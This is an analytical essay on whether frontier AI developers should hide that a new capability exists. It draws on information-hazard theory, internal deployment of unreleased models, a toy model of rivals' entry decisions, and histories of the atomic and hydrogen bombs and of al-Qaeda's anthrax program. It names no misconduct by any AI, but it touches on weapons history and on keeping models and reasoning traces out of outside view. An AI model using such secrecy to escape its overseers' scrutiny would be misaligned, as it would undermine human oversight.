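# Whether Frontier AI Developers Should Conceal That a Capability Exists

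## Hiding that a capability exists and hiding how it works

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the best level yet reached. When one of them gets a system to do something no system could do before, it can practice either of two kinds of secrecy. Method secrecy means announcing the result but hiding how the developer achieved it, like an ordinary trade secret in any industry. Existence secrecy means hiding that there is a result at all. This is harder on everyone else, because governments, software defenders, researchers and the public cannot prepare for a capability they have never heard of.

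The case for existence secrecy rests on the factual claim that knowing a thing is possible is a large part of what a rival needs to do it too. The atomic bomb is still the standard example. With the bomb in mind, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued early in the Cold War that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" toward it. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he drew this conclusion from codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the text is a message and not gibberish. Without that knowledge, every failed attempt might mean that there is nothing to find.

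Wiener's fifty percent is best read as a figure of speech, since he didn't measure it. The real fraction may well differ between a bomb, a drug-discovery model and a mathematical proof. It largely determines how much lead time a developer can gain by hiding a result. Lead time is the gap between when a developer first achieves a capability and when a rival matches it.

### Four things a developer can withhold

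An AI model is a program that gets its behavior from training on data, where an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote out. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A developer with a new capability can hold back:

- the fact that the result exists
- the direction, meaning which general approach worked
- the method, meaning the details someone would need to do it again
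- the weights, or whatever else the finished product is (a proof, say, or a piece of code)

Each of these can stay hidden after the ones above it have become public. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system that predicts, among other things, how proteins interact with potential drugs. The company said it was previewing a subset of the system's capabilities. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the 27-page technical report gave impressive results but very little information on how to achieve them. The company's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, which all machine-learning projects use.

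So outsiders knew the result existed but had to guess how Isomorphic had achieved it. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought pharmaceutical companies' private data, and that nobody outside knew how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a competing open-source model called Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, judging by his own team's gains. A team that thinks private data made the difference will look for data deals, while one that agrees with Corso will work with public data. The announcement didn't settle the question, but it gave everyone a target, and Corso called it "a new baseline to match." It also gave a clue about the method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, noticed that IsoDDE did well on molecules very unlike those in its training data, and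 inferred that Isomorphic must have done something new.

OpenAI revealed more in September 2024 when it announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) identified the general method as large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), applied to the text the model writes while it thinks. OpenAI also reported that results kept improving as it used more computing power in training and let the model think for longer. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data.

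For years, AI developers commonly published their methods but kept their products private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that in 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, but only sometimes released the code. A rival with the method must still pay for its own training run, but it knows what to build. Google DeepMind described its AlphaFold systems, the protein models that came before IsoDDE, in depth in journal articles. Scientific American reported that within two years of AlphaFold 3's release, other groups' models with similar designs had nearly matched it.

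The order of the list has exceptions. A thief who copies the weights gets a working capability without learning the method, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such a holder can use and modify the model with no oversight from the company that made it. A research direction can also be public long before outsiders know that it works. The alignment company Conjecture built its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) around this possibility. The policy forbids staff to leak code or new techniques that train AI systems faster. It also forbids them to reveal that the company has used an already published technique, since that would tell outsiders that a serious team tried it and thought it worth using.

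These secrets also leak in different ways. To steal weights, a thief has to copy a digital file. Know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. They counted 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain this know-how, though they think practical precautions would cut the risk substantially. Revealing that a capability exists takes even less information, since one sentence is enough.

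The number of people who know it therefore matters. Conjecture calculated that if 30 people each have a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 74 percent. It falls to 21 percent if each person's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent. These figures assume that each person's lapse is independent of the others'. In response, Conjecture keeps a written list of who knows each secret, and staff may tell colleagues only that they are working on a secret project.

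Restricting information this way also harms the organization itself. During the Second World War, an integral equation that Wiener had helped to solve came up in three military projects at three levels of secrecy. The projects could not share information about it, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries for all of them to have the result. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, probably more, and thought an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the work to do as much damage.

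### Information hazards and idea hazards

The vocabulary for discussing the dangers of true information comes largely from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is the risk that a general idea creates by spreading, "even without a data-rich detailed specification," because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest.

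In the terms used above, a leaked method or set of weights is a data hazard and a leaked direction is an idea hazard. News of existence is thinner than either. It conveys that there is an answer and may not convey where to look. Bostrom nevertheless mentions it under idea hazards, remarking that sometimes the mere demonstration that something is possible makes it likelier that someone will set out to replicate it and succeed. (A separate term, attention hazard, covers the risk of pointing at a potent idea that is already public.)

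Bostrom's paper catalogues ways in which information can do harm, but expressly leaves aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Without estimates of these, the existence of idea hazards doesn't justify a policy of silence. It also matters who is harmed. Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for the risk that a competitor learns something and grows stronger at one's own expense. A rival's catching up is bad for the leading company by definition, but showing that it is bad for anybody else requires a separate argument.

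Bostrom's later paper on openness gives one reason to keep methods secret. If everybody has the same algorithms, the race gets closer, and a leader in a close race cannot pause for safety work without giving up the lead. In his view, openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do now and what its makers expect next, may also intensify the race, but it lets governments see when they need to step in and gives societies time to adapt. He thinks openness about technical details and code does less for this kind of foresight. If he is right, the public loses a lot of warning when a company hides a result, but rather little when it hides only the method.

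### Three practices in dispute

Delaying announcements is the mildest of the disputed practices. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication.

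If no public product contains the finding, such an embargo hides all of it for half a year, including its existence. If customers can already see the capability at work, the embargo protects only the direction and the method. A short head start can be valuable in either case. Bostrom cites an old point from economics that whoever first learns that a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge.

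Embargoes may drive researchers away from a company, since researchers like to publish and build reputations. DeepMind became worse at attracting and keeping researchers over the period when it tightened its publication rules. Analysts at Zeki, whose report tracks such moves, think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the rules caused the decline, and better offers elsewhere could also explain it.

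OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning traces, the intermediate text the model writes while working toward an answer (also called its chain of thought), and shows users a summary instead. Its stated reasons include user experience, "competitive advantage", and keeping the traces useful for monitoring the model. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted the competitive reason as stopping other companies from training their own models on the traces.

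A rival without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Hiding the model's reasoning traces therefore protects the method and, indirectly, the finished model. It cannot conceal that the capability exists, because any customer can watch the model solve the problem.

Keeping a breakthrough for internal use can protect all four things at once. Internal deployment here means a developer's own use of a model it has not released, which is close to the definition in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any model doing sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too.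 The narrower definition is more useful for the question of concealment, since a model on sale is not secret. An earlier example of the practice is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies will do with models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. One participant predicted that a company would sell cheaper models distilled from its strongest model and hold back the strongest one, partly because rivals could distill it. The public would then be unable to tell how far the products on sale lag behind the internal model.

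A company can disclose that a model exists without releasing it, for example by publishing test results but not the weights. It may also be unable to keep the model secret. Interview participants said that commercial pressure, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting bring capabilities into the open. In November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote that employees of two leading developers feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. The employees disclosed these fears without a product launch to prompt them.

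When nothing leaks, outsiders know little about a developer's internal models. Companies tell the public what a model can do at about the time they release it, but it is unclear whether they assess internal models in the same way, according to Stix and colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Charnock and colleagues want developers to report regularly on internal models, including any jump in capabilities, but they accept a version of the argument for silence. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up. They propose selective disclosure, in which regulators and auditors would get the sensitive details and the public would get summaries or a delayed account.

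### What news of success is worth to a rival

In a simple case, we can calculate how much a rival gains from learning only that an approach has worked. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to spend $100 million on a research program. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the approach can work at all. If it can, the rival's own team has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, and success earns $500 million. The expected return before subtracting the cost is 0.2 × 0.6 × $500 million, or $60 million. This is less than the $100 million cost, so the rival does not start the program.

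Then another developer announces that it has made the approach work, which raises the 20 percent to 100 percent and changes nothing else. The expected return is now 0.6 × $500 million, or $300 million, so the rival enters.

The break-even point is the prior belief *p* at which *p* × $300 million equals the $100 million cost, which is one third.

| Rival's belief that the approach can work | Expected return before the news | Choice before the news | Choice after the news |
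|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | Stay out | Enter |
| 20% | $60 million | Stay out | Enter |
| 33⅓% | $100 million | Indifferent | Enter |
| 50% | $150 million | Enter | Enter |
| 80% | $240 million | Enter | Enter |

A rival that is already 80 percent confident the capability is possible would enter anyway, so the announcement doesn't change its choice. The value of hiding that a capability exists therefore depends on what rivals already believe. Secrecy can preserve the developer's whole lead if a rival doubts the capability is possible, but in this model it has no value against a rival already confident enough to enter, however well the developer keeps the secret.

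The break-even belief falls as the payoff from success rises. If success earned $1 billion, it would fall to one sixth, and the 20 percent skeptic would try to build the capability even without knowing that it exists. Where the expected payoff is very large, concealment may deter few serious rivals.

A rumor can also be enough to persuade a doubtful rival to pursue the approach. If the rival believes there is a 20 percent chance that it works, the odds are one to four. A rumor that is twice as likely to circulate if the approach works as if it doesn't would double those odds to one to two, which is a belief of exactly one third. Any stronger rumor would lead the rival to pursue the approach.

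Keeping the method secret lowers a different number, the 60 percent chance that an outside team succeeds once it knows the approach works. If the method is so hard to guess that this chance falls below 20 percent, the expected return stays below $100 million and the announcement attracts no competitors. The developer can then announce the capability without losing much of its lead.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the news identifies the approach, which announcements often don't do. If the rival learns only that one of four equally likely approaches worked, each has a 25 percent chance of being the right one. A program on any single approach then has an expected return of $75 million, and the rival still stays out. If the rival also learns which approach worked, the expected return rises to $300 million. In a case like this, most of the apparent value of knowing that a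 capability is possible comes from knowing which approach works.

Imitation also takes time, which the model does not include. Bostrom observes that because copying an idea and making it work takes effort, its originator may enjoy a period of effective monopoly even when the idea is freely available. If a rival enters on the day of the announcement and needs two years to finish, the leader still has two years without competition from it. The rival may also earn less by finishing second. If second place earns less than about $167 million, the rival should stay out even though it now knows for certain that the approach works, and an announcement could then deter competitors.

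Pride and fear are harder to model. A company may enter at an expected loss because it cannot bear to be behind or fears what the leader will do with the lead. Also, in the model, the rival chooses only whether to enter, while real companies also choose how much to spend. The rival at 80 percent has no entry decision left to make, but it can still double its budget the week after the announcement.

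## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the United States used one on Hiroshima. One popular explanation is that the bomb's only real secret was that it could work, and Hiroshima revealed this to everyone. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces this argument to scientists who opposed calls for more secrecy in the late 1940s. They assumed that secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, which was hopeless because physicists in every country study the same nature. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American program to build the bomb), would have answered that secrecy only had to make the bomb slower and more expensive for others to build. Wellerstein sees some merit in both positions.

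Soviet spies had been reporting on Western work on the bomb since 1941, so Moscow knew about the project and had much of the method before Hiroshima proved that the method worked.

### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep dangerous nuclear research secret before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb was possible. Since 1933 he had been thinking about chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons (uncharged particles) that break up more nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history that draws on the participants' own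 papers.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Whether a chain reaction could follow depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the answer secret, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" to the proposal.

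On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. The letter itself (Joliot and Szilard correspondence, 1939) was more tentative. According to Weart's summary, Szilard wrote that some restriction might be necessary and that he might send a cable about it later. Two days after that letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission research but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

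Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing independently. Germany had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* supported the plan.

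Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he expected somebody to break the pact and publish first, which could cost him funding for nuclear power research. He and his colleagues also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had already mistakenly credited a group in Washington with the discovery, which made the French think the secret was out. The Washington group had seen only a harmless side effect. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own history, attributes the refusal to one published letter.

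On April 22 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany two groups of physicists separately wrote to the authorities, and official research programs followed in both countries. This supports the claim that news that something is feasible brings in rivals. Weart believes that only Paris and Columbia were doing the decisive experiment at the time, so an agreement between the two laboratories could have delayed the news. The delay would probably have been short, because physicists in several countries were working on the same question.

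### The journals go quiet

The American government set up a uranium committee in 1939 but left censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper too. In it, Turner predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium, but he did not realize that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

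On June 15, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the protests to win support for a plan he had already begun to promote. He asked journal editors to send him every paper related to fission. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a limited group and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the censorship covered all American fission research, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

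### Graphite

One result that Columbia withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, and a good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite was the convenient candidate. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, moderates better but was very scarce.

In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a passing neutron, and got 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually took Szilard's side. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured German graphite at 9.2 millibarns and attributed 7.5 of that to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so Bothe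 concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The Germans pursued heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war by correcting a German error. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data and recalculated both sides' wartime measurements. Bothe's figure was about 20 percent too high, mainly because he relied on a faulty value, also used by Fermi, for how carbon scatters neutrons. Even with the measurements corrected, German graphite was worse than any the Americans considered, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

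| Material | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, from purer Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, made for Fermi's first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Bothe had tried to measure the impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but some of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe, and his ash lacked boron too. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron in April 1941. The German army's February 1942 review acknowledged impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers needed the coke that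 remained. American physicists avoided the problem when they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

Fermi's figure was also partly luck. Park and colleagues think experimental errors made it so low, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German program, had already predicted 3.0 in 1939. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have suspected his graphite sooner, but he would still have had no better graphite. Keeping the figure secret probably mattered much less than Weart supposed.

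### Flerov reads the journals

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research largely stopped and Flerov went into military training. He kept urging his colleagues to resume the work, without success. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

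Flerov knew the field well enough to notice what was missing without the help of a spy or a stolen document. TIME even reported the censorship during the war, adding that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to disguise the gap.

Flerov could infer from the silence only that capable people took the idea of a bomb seriously enough to hide it. He could not infer that a bomb worked, because in April 1942 nobody had built a working reactor. Conjecture's rule not to reveal which published techniques it uses similarly guards against outsiders inferring which ideas it takes seriously.

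The letter's effect is also uncertain. Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw this, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov was also not the first to appeal to the leadership. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had urged military use of atomic energy based on recent research papers, most of them foreign. Soviet physicists had therefore also drawn conclusions from the journals while the papers were still appearing.

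### What the spies supplied

The Soviet government already had better evidence than Flerov's. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not the tons others had imagined. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, checked their reasoning and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information.

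Soviet physicists could have told Beria that the number was plausible. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had already calculated that 10 kilograms would be enough, in a paper that the German invasion kept them from publishing. They had relied on a 1940 article on critical mass by Peierls, who later recalled wondering whether to publish it.

On September 28, 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German research, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the spies with overturning an earlier assumption that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. So the spies provided news that a bomb was feasible, as well as technical details. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the MAUD report that autumn and judged the bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He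 could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and became known for his remarkable intuition.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, gave the Soviets the most valuable details. He reported that plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously, which the Soviets could not have measured because they had no plutonium. This spontaneous splitting is why a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives crush the core from all sides at once. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the design.

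Even so, the Soviet project remained small. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing Holloway's research, notes that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test. Holloway estimates that the project had about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

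This is good evidence that proof of success matters even to a rival that already has much of the method. Like the confident company in the earlier calculation, the Soviet Union had already entered, and the news changed how much it spent. But feasibility alone doesn't explain the crash program. Hiroshima also made Stalin fear that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and the end of the war against Germany had freed people and money.

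A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project. It described which ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material had worked, and roughly how. Groves allowed this because he thought anyone could soon piece together the broad outline from newspapers, but he tried to protect the details. Critics at the time objected that the outline was the valuable part, because a country that knew which route to take would work out the details itself. Smyth's outline gave what this report calls the direction, and Fuchs had already passed on much of the method.

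Between the first and second American editions of the Smyth Report, the editors removed a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the second edition but included the missing sentence word for word. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948, he concluded that a Soviet specialist had gone through the text in great detail. Removing the sentence may only have drawn attention to it.

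The Soviet government had its own reasons to praise the Smyth Report. After Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring in 1946, the Soviets officially replied, according to TIME, that the secrets were available in published works such as Smyth's.

### How much time the spies saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited "some estimates" that the spies together had sped it up by about two years. Historians tend to be more cautious. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviets would have been slower without the intelligence but did not say by how much. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the information and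 redid the work themselves.

Fuchs's description could not solve the largest problem, making the nuclear material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. A Soviet mission to Germany that year had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By these rough figures, one hidden stockpile saved about as much time as Fuchs did on the lower estimate.

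The first Soviet reactor, an experimental one, started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and a production reactor followed in June 1948. The Soviets then copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Even so, they took about 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, the same as the Americans, who had started without a design. The Soviet Union was rebuilding a devastated country, so it might have taken much longer without help. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947.

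### Hidden from Congress

The project's secrecy worked better in Washington. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the bomb, but only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. Congressional leaders hid it under the phrase "expediting production," as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 Statecraft interview. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating government waste, became suspicious, and the secretary of war asked him to trust the administration. When a reporter heard about the money, the Speaker of the House appealed to his patriotism, and the reporter did not publish the story.

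Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who inspected military sites at his own expense, realized that something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because officials would not let him visit. Like Flerov, he learned that there was a secret from the effort to protect it. He kept asking until Roosevelt approved a visit.

Truman did not get a full explanation until he became president in April 1945, three and a half years after the MAUD report reached Moscow. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, but Wellerstein notes that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's 1944 internal history nevertheless expressed confidence that prompt action had prevented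 any substantial espionage. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019).

Secrecy thus kept most elected representatives from debating the bomb before it was used, while the Soviet Union, later America's chief rival, was reading the technical reports.

### News without the method

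The Soviet Union had a detailed design for the atomic bomb by June 1945 and proof that the bomb worked by August, so this case cannot show how much knowing only that a bomb was possible would have helped. The hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, is closer to a test of that. The early American ideas for it that Fuchs passed on turned out to be misleading, and Peierls reports that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks.

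In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. In early 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build one, and within about a month Stalin signed orders for a Soviet program. Truman's announcement revealed only an intention, since the Americans did not yet have a working design.

The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons. Holloway says that the Soviets did not learn how powerful it was, were not sure that it had involved fusion, and paid it limited attention. By spring 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive debris, and after the next American tests the Soviets could see that fusion had taken place. They did not work out the design from the debris, but Holloway thinks these tests prompted the search that led them to an equivalent design, which they tested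 in November 1955.

For well over a year, the Soviet Union did not recognize that the American superbomb had succeeded. Once it did, it matched the design in less than two years. This is the best support in nuclear history for hiding that a capability exists, but it is weaker than it looks. Until August 1953, Soviet physicists were busy preparing to test a different hydrogen bomb, and they might not have moved any faster if they had known.

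## Warnings that point at a danger

A warning can help an adversary before anyone has built anything, by showing them where to look, whereas the Soviet physicists were catching up with a weapon that another country had already built. Bostrom calls this risk an attention hazard. Unlike an idea hazard, it can arise even when every fact in the warning has already been published.

### Shortening the search

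Someone who wants to do great harm has more possible methods than anyone has time to investigate, and most would fail or do little damage. A warning from experts singles out the few they believe would work. Bostrom points out that this creates a problem for people who plan defenses, because the better they identify their own side's worst weaknesses, the more an attacker can learn from their conclusions. He also rejects the excuse that the information was already public, because further discussion makes an idea more prominent, and the amount of discussion is one indication of how promising the idea is.

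*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) left the citations out of one paragraph because of this worry. It argues that one link to a published hazard seems nearly harmless, but many such links together put dangerous technical details within everyone's reach.

Applied without limits, this reasoning would rule out discussing any danger. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends using the label "information hazard" only when someone has a specific reason to expect a risk, not for a whole field such as biology.

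Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Flerov made the same inference when he noticed what was missing from American physics journals.

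Suppression that nobody notices doesn't point anyone to the danger, so it matters how early it starts. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, warn that a late attempt draws attention to the dangerous result and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a deadly bird flu virus contagious in mammals. A US government advisory board then recommended against publishing the work, but because Fouchier had already announced the result, the board could at most protect the details. The dispute drew in two governments and the World Health Organization.

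Even a ban can draw attention to a weapon. According to Lewis and colleagues, when countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own.

### The al-Qaeda memo

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book on biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worrying about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

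It came from one of two computers that a Wall Street Journal reporter, Alan Cullison, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller said they had come from Atif's office. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer the Journal bought.

Pita and Gunaratna think the warning Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the US secretary of defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of this was allegedly found later in Afghanistan.

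The evidence is mixed for Lewis and colleagues' unqualified claim that American concern prompted al-Qaeda's program. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition and notes that al-Qaeda's leaders considered acquiring such weapons an obligation years before the September 2001 attacks. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, dates the start of the group's anthrax work to 1997, two years before the message.

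The memo is therefore some evidence that American warnings helped al-Qaeda choose which kind of weapon of mass destruction to pursue, as the theory of attention hazards predicts, but little evidence that they made the group want such weapons. It is also only Zawahiri's account, and he may have cited the enemy's fear because it helped him argue for a program he already favored.

The program failed. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first lead scientist could not get the materials he needed and complained about the lack of money, so Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was still working when the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the program was further along than intelligence agencies had first thought, but Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme."

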